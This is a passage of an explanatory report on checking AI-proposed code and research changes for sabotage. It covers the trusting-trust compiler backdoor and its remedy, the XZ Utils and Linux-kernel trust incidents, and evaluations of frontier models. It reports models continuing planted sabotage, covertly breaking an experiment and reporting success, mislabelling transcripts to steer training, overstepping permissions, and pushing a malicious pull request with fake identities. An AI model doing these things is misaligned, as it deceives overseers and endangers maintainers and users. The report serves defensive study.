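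That calculation assumes the model misbehaves at random. If the model has a stable reason to make this change fail, that reason applies to every draft, so all three may contain sabotage. Comparing the drafts could still help if the model wrote each one without seeing the others and put its flaws in different places. But the low figure for same-model voting shows how similar one model's programs can be even when nobody intends it. A draft from a different developer's model is probably better evidence, though it may share many of the same unintentional errors.

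A disagreement between drafts is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's control system for wing flaps and slats, which ran two programs and disconnected itself if their results differed by too much. The crew could still land the aircraft using backup procedures. The fallback for proposed code is even simpler, since the developer can keep the existing version until someone explains the difference.

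Drafts also need outputs that a program can compare. Every program in the 1986 experiment had to produce the same 241 true-or-false results. Knight and Leveson also gave all the students one function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding had made correct programs appear to disagree in an earlier experiment. Nogueira and colleagues left out six problems that had more than one valid output. Comparing outputs is easy for two versions of a sorting routine but harder for two designs for a new feature, which may both be good and have almost nothing in common.

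Research drafts are even harder to check this way, because honest researchers can reach opposite results from the same data, as the teams in the immigration study did. A disagreement between two drafts is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. The developer can narrow the task by choosing the data, the measure and the method of analysis in advance, then having two authors run the analysis separately and comparing their numbers. This would expose tampering with the calculation by either author. It would not protect against a misleading choice of data or measure, so the developer should not leave those choices to the proposer.

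## What happens after a harmful change is accepted

Developers can often remove a harmful change after accepting it, so a missed flaw is not always a disaster. How much work it takes to remove the change, and whether removal undoes the harm, depend largely on what happened between acceptance and discovery.

### How an accepted flaw spreads

Other code may call or copy a flawed function once it is in the codebase, and a research team may plan its next experiments around a false result. To remove the flaw, the developer has to find everything that depends on it.

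The number of dependent changes can grow faster than the codebase. Suppose that one of the 1,000 changes in a codebase is flawed, and that each new change builds on k earlier ones picked at random. As long as the affected changes remain a small share of the total, their expected number T, once the codebase has N changes, is roughly

T ≈ (N / 1,000)^k.

Suppose a flawed change is the 1,000th accepted into a codebase, and each later change builds on earlier ones chosen at random. When the codebase reaches 10,000 changes, the flaw affects about 10 of them if each change builds on one earlier change, and about 100 if each builds on two. Real changes don't build on earlier ones at random, and code that uses a flawed function may do no harm. But somebody has to check that code before removing the function, so removal takes more work the longer the flaw stays.

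A flaw can also become harmful long after acceptance. A script that doesn't check its input may do no damage while only its author runs it. If another team later connects it to a public website, the same lines become a vulnerability, but they don't appear in the diff that the reviewer of that change sees.

### Harm that a revert cannot undo

Reverting a harmful change restores the code but does not undo everything the code did. If a faulty billing program overcharged customers, a company that kept the records can recalculate the bills and refund the difference. If the program deleted those records, recovery depends on a backup that the program could not delete. If a change sent customers' medical files or a model's weights to an outsider, reverting it does not remove the outsider's copy.

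Harmful changes to research can also cause both reversible and irreversible harm. A team can withdraw a false conclusion, but it can't recover the months it spent following it up. If the conclusion was that a model was safe to release, and the developer published the weights, other people will already have copies.

Finding a harmful change early limits the damage from a program that overcharges people, because the total grows every day. It helps much less if the code leaks data within seconds of first running. To prevent that kind of harm, the developer has to rely on checks before accepting the change and on limits to what the code can access. Releasing a change to a few users first also helps, since it keeps the damage small while people look for problems.

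### Thompson's compiler

Some flaws survive even after they are completely removed from the source code. The classic example involves a *compiler*, a program that translates the source code people write into a *binary*, the file a computer runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so developers use the old compiler's binary to build the new compiler.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler binary with two hidden additions. The first inserts a backdoor when the binary compiles the login program, and the second inserts both additions when it compiles a new version of the compiler. The source code of both programs could then be clean, so reading it would not reveal the backdoor. Recompiling the compiler would not help either, because the altered binary would do the recompiling.

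Thompson built such a compiler at Bell Labs, though accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the targeted group never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes, says that someone in another department saw the binary grow slightly each time it compiled itself.

The same thing could happen in a proposal loop that accepts changes to its own tools, such as the compiler or the test runner. A flaw in one of these tools could affect every later turn, even after someone reverted the change that introduced it. Comparing the tool's current source with a trusted old version would not be enough, because a harmful version in between may have built the binary now in use. Wheeler therefore recommends examining every change to a compiler's source, or repeating the test he describes at every release.

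### Wheeler's remedy

Wheeler's test, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler to check the first. He credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who posted it in 1998. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source s, and the independent compiler T. The test has four steps:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows only that the compiler can reproduce itself, which Thompson's altered compiler could do too, but without it the later comparison would mean nothing.
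2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. The bytes of B will normally differ from those of A, because T translates code in its own way. But B should behave exactly as A should, since both are translations of s.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result of the third step with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and B are the same program in two forms and must produce the same output from the same input. The first step showed that A turns s into A, so B must too. The suspect binary never runs in the second and third steps, so it cannot influence the result. If A contains something that s does not, the two files in the last step will differ.

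A match is good evidence only under certain assumptions:

- T, and the computer it runs on, must not contain hidden behaviour that would alter the result in the same way as A's. An unrelated backdoor in T does not matter.
- T must interpret everything in s as A does, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The settings, libraries and other inputs that affect the output must be the same in the first and third steps.
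- The compiler must be *deterministic*, which means that the same inputs always give the same output.
- The developer must have obtained genuine copies of A and s, and must be able to trust the program that compares the files.

The first assumption is the hardest to verify. Wheeler suggests choosing a T from a different developer, or one much older than A, because an attacker would have had to prepare T for a compiler that did not yet exist. T needs less independence from A than N-version programming requires between versions, because an honest mistake in T usually produces a mismatch that somebody will investigate, and T could hide a backdoor in A only if it contained a matching one.

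Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the popular compiler gcc as T. Gcc could not compile the oldest version of the Tiny C source he used until he removed some optional annotations. Differences in how the two compilers handled certain kinds of numbers also caused problems. Mismatches will often have innocent causes like these, so a developer needs time to explain them before treating one as a sign of tampering.

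A match shows only that everything in the binary comes from the source. A backdoor visible in the source will also be in the binary, and finding it depends on the reviewers, who miss many flaws.

*Reproducible builds* apply a simpler version of this comparison to ordinary software. A build is reproducible if independent people who compile the same source get exactly the same file. If their file differs from the one the developer distributes, someone may have tampered with the developer's build machine or with the file itself. The difference may also be accidental, as in LinuxSecurity's example of a package that changes when rebuilt a minute later because the file records the time. Reproducible builds would not expose Thompson's compiler if everyone compiled with the same altered binary, which is why Wheeler's method needs a second compiler.

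### How XZ Utils came to trust an attacker

Thompson drew a different lesson from his example: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." In 2024 a backdoor turned up in XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems use, and the person who put it there had spent two years earning trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the main dates for this contributor, who used the name Jia Tan:

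| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| February 2022 | Lasse Collin, who runs the project, accepts a change from Jia Tan |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can add changes without Collin's approval |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first release with the backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, reports it |

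Collin maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby and had said he had too little time for it. Several other correspondents, probably fictitious, pressed him to share control. Meanwhile, Jia Tan did useful work. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes from December 2022 onwards and, in notes on the site of the Tukaani project, which includes XZ, marked most of them as fine, often after small corrections. A reviewer who judged Jia Tan by past work would have had good reason to approve the next change.

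Freund was running speed tests, not reviewing XZ, when he found the backdoor. He wanted little else running on the machine during the tests, according to *A backdoor in xz* (Freund, 2024). He noticed that the remote-login software was using a surprising amount of processing time, even for login attempts that failed immediately, and looked into why. If the backdoor had not slowed anything down, it might have stayed in place much longer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered.

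The backdoor had been public for less than five weeks and had mostly reached test versions of Linux systems. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* adds openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, knew of no affected stable version, according to Bonaccorso (2024), in *xz-utils security update*. Even so, distributions had to do much more than replace one library:

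- Debian went back to an older version of XZ and stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines. It also postponed its next stable update to investigate, as Norwood announced.
- Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, discarded every package it had built for the coming version since 26 February and built them all again on fresh machines. Canonical's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) put the delay to the test release at one week.
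- Progress Linux (2024), a smaller distribution, found that two of its own servers had been running affected versions. It audited all its code repositories and packages and found no sign of tampering.
- Developers of another compression project, libarchive, reverted an earlier change by the same contributor, according to a post on the oss-sec mailing list. The change looked minor, but nobody had a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt any more.

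Canonical rebuilt its packages because of the same worry Thompson raised. If the backdoor had interfered with a build machine, packages from that machine could have been harmful even though their source was clean. Rebuilding everything took a week, but it meant Canonical didn't have to find out which packages, if any, were affected.

Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after the discovery. He explains in *xz backdoor* (2024) that the project considered erasing the harmful files from its history, which would have meant dropping eight changes, but decided to keep the history intact. The files were harmless without a part that was never in the repository, and people studying the incident can still see who added what.

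### What it costs to withdraw trust

When developers stop trusting a contributor, they have to decide what to do with everything that contributor has already added. Linux kernel developers faced this decision in 2021. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers had sent them changes under false names, some of them flawed on purpose, to see whether reviewers would notice. When a new batch of poor changes arrived from the university in April 2021, many developers suspected that the experiment had resumed.

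Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked colleagues to accept nothing more from the university. The next day he posted *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* to the Linux kernel mailing list (2021), proposing to revert 190 *commits* (recorded changes to the code). He planned to remove everything first, then restore whatever proved valid. At least one developer objected there that a huge revert was a bad idea.

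In practice the developers reviewed the changes before removing them. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, explained in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever a reviewer found the original change valid. The search also widened to people from the university who had used other email addresses. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, published the outcome for the Linux Foundation's advisory board on 5 May, 15 days after the ban:

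| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 (80%) |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 (9%) |
| Incorrect, but already fixed by other developers | 25 (6%) |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 (3%) |
| Older than the research group, no obvious problems | 9 (2%) |
| Incorrect, removed at the author's request | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | 435 |

Nobody found a deliberate vulnerability in the kernel. Reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid change sent under the false names. They accepted one change from the experiment, but it turned out to be valid because its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. The developers still removed it because it was sent under a false name, and it is among the 39.

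The other 38 appear to be ordinary mistakes that were still in the kernel. Some were serious, according to LWN. Day-to-day maintenance had fixed 25 flawed commits, so it had missed more than it caught. Revert rates miss flaws like these 38, which nobody knew about until distrust gave people a reason to look. The commits labeled "correct" may also contain flaws. The report's detailed list calls them "apparently correct", and the people who re-read them could miss flaws like any other reviewers.

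The review took a lot of work. A commenter on LWN counted 85 developers thanked in the report, while the number is 95 in slides from the Kernel Recipes (2025) conference. Either count works out to about five commits per developer, on top of their normal work. A mass revert would have been quicker, but it would have removed at least 349 sound changes, most of them bug fixes, to get rid of 39 unsound ones.

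An AI model can leave a far larger backlog. At the rates He and colleagues found, 100 developers using the same model would submit about 48,000 AI-written pull requests a year, or 110 times as many changes as the kernel developers re-examined. No company could review them all again in two weeks. It would have to start with the code where a flaw would do the most damage, and revert changes that aren't needed enough to justify a review. LWN reports that the kernel developers also removed some changes to old drivers because nobody could be bothered to check them.

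### What makes reversal possible

The kernel developers could find the suspect changes because every commit records an author, but they had to search for ten email addresses. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university then reported an address they had missed, though none of the four changes sent from it had been accepted. In the XZ case, the commits had no digital signatures, so Collin had to look for signs that someone had forged the names. He found none. He and Jia Tan had also sometimes agreed to record a change under the other's name.

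If engineers submit a model's code under their own names, a search by author will not find it. A company therefore needs to record which version of a model wrote each change, in case it later distrusts that version. A record of the agent's session would help the company trace anything the agent did outside the diff.

Small changes are easier to undo. The kernel developers could keep 349 commits and fix 39 because each commit did one limited thing. If a model had put the same work into 10 huge changes, each would probably have contained several of the flaws, and reverting it would have removed good code too. Small changes still become entangled when later ones rewrite the same lines. Collin found some series of commits in XZ so tangled that he reviewed only the final result. That is reasonable for a compression library but would be risky for a compiler, since a compiler's earlier versions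 are used to build its later ones.

Reproducible builds let a developer confirm that a harmful change has been completely removed. After the developer reverts the change, anyone can rebuild the program and check that the distributed file matches the cleaned source. Without reproducible builds, a developer who doesn't trust the build machines has to rebuild everything, as Canonical did.

A research team can recover more easily from a false result if it has kept the raw data, the scripts and a list of the decisions that relied on each result. It can then rerun the analysis from the last trustworthy point and see which decisions to reconsider. A team that kept only the final report would have to repeat the experiment.

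### Why trained models are harder to restore

A model is in one respect easier to roll back than a program, because a developer who saved the old weights can restore them within minutes. It is much harder to remove one bad influence from a model and keep everything else it learned.

A developer can often remove one change from source code and keep the rest, but can't do the same with a training step. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and the next step starts from the result. Subtracting the adjustment made at step 500 would not produce the model that would have existed without that step, because every later adjustment depended on it. Deleting the suspect examples from the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. The reliable remedy is to return to a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved before the suspect data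 was used, and repeat the rest of the training without that data. This can be very expensive, and it is impossible if the developer kept neither the checkpoint nor the data.

Wheeler's comparison is hard to apply to models because it needs a deterministic process, and large training runs usually aren't deterministic. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. When many chips work in parallel, the order can vary from run to run, and the small differences grow over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, and a rerun could then match the original weights exactly.

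Even an exact match would establish less than it does for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from the stated data and code, but nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its training data, whereas people can read a program's source to find out what it does. There is also no good counterpart to the second compiler. Two compilers that haven't been tampered with should turn the same source into programs that behave alike, because the rules of the language define what the source means. Nothing similar defines what a model should learn from a dataset, so two models can behave differently even if nobody tampered with their training, and a difference between them is weak evidence of tampering.

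Thompson's problem also arises when one model helps to make the next. A model may write training examples for its successor, grade the successor's answers or choose which data to keep. Anthropic's risk assessment treats poisoned training data as a possible source of hidden behaviour. If the first model planted such behaviour in the second, retiring the first would not remove it, and the second might pass it on. The developer would have to go back to a checkpoint and a dataset from before the first model became involved, and these may be several generations old by the time anyone notices.

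## Whether current models sabotage the changes they propose

How much review makes sense depends partly on how likely a model is to attempt sabotage. So far, researchers testing current models have found little unprompted sabotage outside contrived scenarios. They have found that models occasionally continue sabotage that is already under way when they take over a task. They have also found that models do a good deal of harm without aiming to, because they pursue their tasks too aggressively. In one case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

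### Unprompted sabotage of safety research

The most direct tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a preview version of Opus 4.7) work as research agents in a simulated AI company. The tasks gave the models opportunities to sabotage safety research, but nobody asked them to. The researchers found no instance of sabotage.

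An earlier AISI study had a similar result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. Some of the tasks involved research on the tested model itself, because a model might have more reason to interfere with work that could lead to its modification. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research. In the later study, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview almost never refused.

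A refusal delays the developer's work, but the developer can see that it happened. Unfinished work is harder to interpret. All four models in the later study sometimes completed only part of a task, probably because of the limits of their ability, but diffuse sabotage could look the same. To distinguish limited ability from sabotage, a tester has to compare the model's safety research with equally difficult work that it has no reason to undermine. The earlier study included such a comparison, keeping the activities the same but giving them a stated purpose unrelated to safety.

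A test that finds no sabotage also can't rule out a low rate. If a model sabotaged one change in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs would find no sabotage about 90% of the time. At that rate, a company that accepted 48,000 of the model's changes a year, the figure estimated earlier for 100 developers, would receive about five sabotaged ones.

### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

Kirk and colleagues ran a second test on the same four models. They placed each model partway through a task in which the earlier steps had already started to undermine the research, and looked at what it did next.

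| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Preview | 0% |

These rates apply only to sessions in which sabotage has already begun. If that were true of one session in 1,000, a 7% rate would mean that the model continued sabotage in about seven of every 100,000 sessions. But an agent in a proposal loop often picks up unfinished work from another agent or from an earlier session of the same model, so a model that continues the sabotage it finds could spread it from one session to several.

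In most cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match what it did or reported. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of covert reasoning about sabotage.

The earlier steps were artificial, and a model that noticed it had not taken them might behave differently, for instance by disowning them. Kirk and colleagues found that the models rarely noticed. But Opus 4.7 Preview was unusually likely to mention that it might be in a test, so its 0% is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

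Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment reports what appears to be the same result for Mythos Preview, and says the outside partner tested an early version. After seeing problems in early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that start after the model has already misbehaved. The tasks reward the model for admitting what went wrong and not making it worse. The 7% rate may therefore overstate how often the released version would continue sabotage.

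### Overeager agents

In May, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) introduced an automated system that Google DeepMind researchers used to test the company's own Gemini models. Gram builds on Petri, an open-source tool. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and simulates the user and the environment while another model works as an agent. All 17 scenarios in Gram gave the agent some incentive to sabotage.

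The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the rate rose to as much as 8% with an auditor that tried harder to provoke misbehaviour. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to "overeagerness", with some models playing the role the scenario seemed to offer and others pursuing the stated goal so hard that they ignored limits a sensible employee would have understood.

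To find the causes of sabotage, a second model changed details of a scenario and ran it again. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent, and the Gemini models sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0.2% when the second model removed a sentence about wiping the agent's weights, and fell further when it also removed a description of the agent as powerful and working in a sandbox. Lindner and colleagues found more generally that sabotage fell close to zero in realistic surroundings with fewer nudges.

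One of the researchers argued in the discussion under the post that a model whose conduct depends so heavily on a few phrases is misaligned in practice, since people will not manage to keep all such phrases out of its instructions. This seems right for a company that wants to know whether an agent is safe to use. It matters less for judging whether the model is a saboteur, because a model that misbehaves only when a phrase triggers it is unlikely to carry out a plan across many changes.

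An overeager agent can leave the same damage in code as a saboteur, but reviewers have a better idea of where to look, because overeager agents tend to cause damage where a restriction blocked them from their goal.

### Models that object to their instructions

A model may also interfere with a change whose purpose it disagrees with. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a fictional AI company. The agent was running an experiment to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. According to the project's history, the agent had objected that this would stop the model from saying it withdrew consent. The project leader had overruled the objection and restricted the agent's right to post in the discussion.

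Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs. It told the team about the interference in eight of those runs and hid it in the other 11. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, it reported a successful experiment although its change had made the experiment ineffective. It admitted this when the project leader asked whether the experiment had used the approved inputs and whether the summary left out any local changes.

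Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one covert change in 20 runs. The other ten models made none in 20 runs each, but by the 3/n rule from the section on tests, any one of them could still make covert changes in up to about 15% of runs in this scenario. Most of the models sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs and told the team each time. A model that does this still overrides the people in charge, but they know about its decision and can reverse it.

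Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until they found failures, mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might have a weakness that a different scenario would have exposed. The result therefore shows that a widely used model can covertly sabotage research for reasons of its own, but not how often this happens in ordinary work or how models compare.

Objections can also affect how a model judges other models' work, and developers now use such judgements in training and monitoring. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues had models label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said that transcripts labelled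 "compliant" would be used this way instead, the error rate dropped to 16.7%. Both conditions used the same transcripts, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the errors.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable label. A missing label is better for a developer than a false one because it is easier to notice. Models from other companies gave the wrong label in at most 14.4% of cases under the original definition. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might do worse on different subjects.

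### The July 2026 attack on an open-source project

In the summer of 2026, AISI tested how well models could break into simulated computer networks, and during the tests some of the models acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

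In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a pull request with malicious code to a public open-source project. It then used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, much as the probably fictitious correspondents had pressed the maintainer of XZ. The maintainer refused. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it observed that in several cases people's alertness rather than a technical barrier had prevented harm.

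The agents' aim was to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Several conditions made the behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use:

- AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity in the public versions of the models.
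- The agents had no explicit instructions about what they could do on the internet. OpenAI notes that the task did name the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not.
- In some runs, a mistake in the setup led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

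The rate of nine runs out of 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would have a less worrying motive, but the maintainer would have received the same code.

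In one of the few real cases where a model proposed a harmful change and tried to get it accepted, the maintainer refused it. This is encouraging, but the change came from an unknown account, and an employee reviewing a pull request from the company's own coding agent has less reason to be suspicious.

### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI then built simulations to measure how often models would attempt this kind of *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. AISI published the results for OpenAI's models on 28 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The tests involved no live systems, and AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

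Clearer instructions did not fully solve the problem. After AISI rewrote the task to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company could make use of these requests for permission by sending them to a person who can refuse.

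OpenAI's own tests give a very different impression of the same two models. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as much less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The company also ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, of how often each model went beyond an authorised target.

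| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (Help Net Security, on AISI's tests) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target (Socket, quoting OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in coding tasks (OpenAI) | about twice as many as Astra | about half as many as Sol |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can behave better on everyday coding tasks and worse on a hard hacking challenge. Astra is also a more capable attacker, and AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and ability. The difference in ability can be large. In another AISI test, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened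 cyber range* (2026). Sol may therefore have started some supply-chain attacks that it could not finish. But ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity in general more often than the other two models.

OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks are probably closer to the daily work of a company that uses a model mainly to write code. AISI's figures are more useful for judging what might happen when an agent has a difficult goal, wide access and no filter.

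Lesser forms of rule-breaking are common in hacking tests. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested sometimes tried to reach its goal through an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit what they had done. A developer who wants to know whether an agent broke a rule should therefore check the record of its actions as well as asking it, even though direct questions did work on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

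### How well the tests represent real work

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make low sabotage rates falsely reassuring. Researchers usually check for this recognition by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. That count is probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI has also shown models a test transcript beside a real one and asked which was the test. A Google researcher commented under the Gram post that this method probably overestimates how well models recognise tests, because a test is much easier to spot beside a real example.

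Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the good results were not mainly due to the model recognising tests. However, Anthropic did not use the technique in its most realistic tests and has no direct evidence that it would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real.

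Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the Google tests, Gemini usually acted more safely when it suspected a test, but it sometimes concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and should pass. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It committed covert sabotage in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

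The Gram experiments showed that artificial scenarios raise the measured rate when they include a threat, a grievance or a role that invites misbehaviour. Such scenarios can also miss problems, because researchers test only the situations they think of. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour it saw in early versions of Mythos Preview came up during complex internal work rather than in its evaluations. AISI discovered the attack on the open-source project by accident, during a test of hacking skill.

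The AISI research tests, Gram and the experiments by Lynch and colleagues all use Petri or build on it, so a model that can recognise Petri's style of simulation could look safe in all of them. Google also has a test that avoids this weakness by giving Gemini coding tasks in the company's real internal research code. Each task gives the model a chance to weaken a safeguard, which an honest agent would have no reason to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* says that unprompted sabotage in this setting would be strong evidence of misalignment. It concludes that current Gemini models do not appear to have a consistent hidden aim, although prompts can lead them into sophisticated scheming.

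### Finding a saboteur before release

Tests before release might reveal a model that is disposed to sabotage its developer's work. To try this out, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They gave these and two harmless versions to an auditor who did not know which were which.

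An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, using the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. The human auditor, who has the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

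The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were left out when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. If a model commits sabotage in 1% of 2,100 transcripts, there are 21 examples to find, but they barely change the average, as with revert rates. The auditor found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

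Some features of the exercise made the auditor's work harder. Even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, and the researchers say the saboteurs' scores would have stood out easily against better-behaved models. But more important features made the work easier. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and all of them sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only does subtly poor work to be much harder to catch, because an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. They have not seen their automated agents make such comparisons effectively.

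An earlier exercise gives some support for that expectation. Without human help, Anthropic's automated audit identified seven of ten models that the company had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which looked like an ordinary lack of ability.

The April 2026 risk assessment describes a more serious miss. Anthropic had trained a model to put flaws into code only under a condition that could plausibly occur in real use. The condition did not arise in the company's alignment audit, which did not detect the model. Anthropic's audits had caught the misaligned models in its three previous exercises of this kind, but the company had worked hard to make the bad behaviour hard to find in only one of them.

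Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment by how widely the misbehaviour is spread. In *coherent misalignment*, a model has a similar bad aim in most situations, even if it often conceals it. In *context-dependent misalignment*, the model has the bad aim only in certain situations and may behave well elsewhere because the aim is absent. A coherently misaligned model could do more damage because it could recognise the best opportunities and coordinate its actions, but an audit would also have more chances to catch it. A model with a narrow trigger is like the backdoored program in the section on tests, since thousands of test transcripts may never include the trigger.

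Anthropic also monitors agents by reading their transcripts during use, and this monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. A separate check flagged the data used to train it. The company says the triggering condition does not occur in its current internal work, so such a model would do no harm there unless that work changed, for example with a new tool. But companies often change their coding agents' tools, and an audit done before such a change may not have covered the model's new working conditions.

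## Calculating how much review is enough

How safe a codebase is depends not only on the catch rate but also on how many changes the model proposes, how often it attempts sabotage, and what the developer does after catching an attempt. Basic probability connects these factors, although some of them are very hard to measure.

### How risk accumulates over many proposals

Let q be the base rate, d the catch rate and n the number of proposals. A proposal adds a harmful change to the codebase if it is harmful, which has probability q, and the check misses it, which has probability 1 − d. Each proposal avoids this outcome with probability 1 − q(1 − d). If the proposals are independent of each other,

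P(at least one harmful change accepted) = 1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^n.

Suppose a model sabotages one change in 1,000 and proposes 2,000 changes, so that it makes two attempts on average.

| Catch rate | Harmful changes accepted, on average | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 63% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 98% | 0.04 | 4% |

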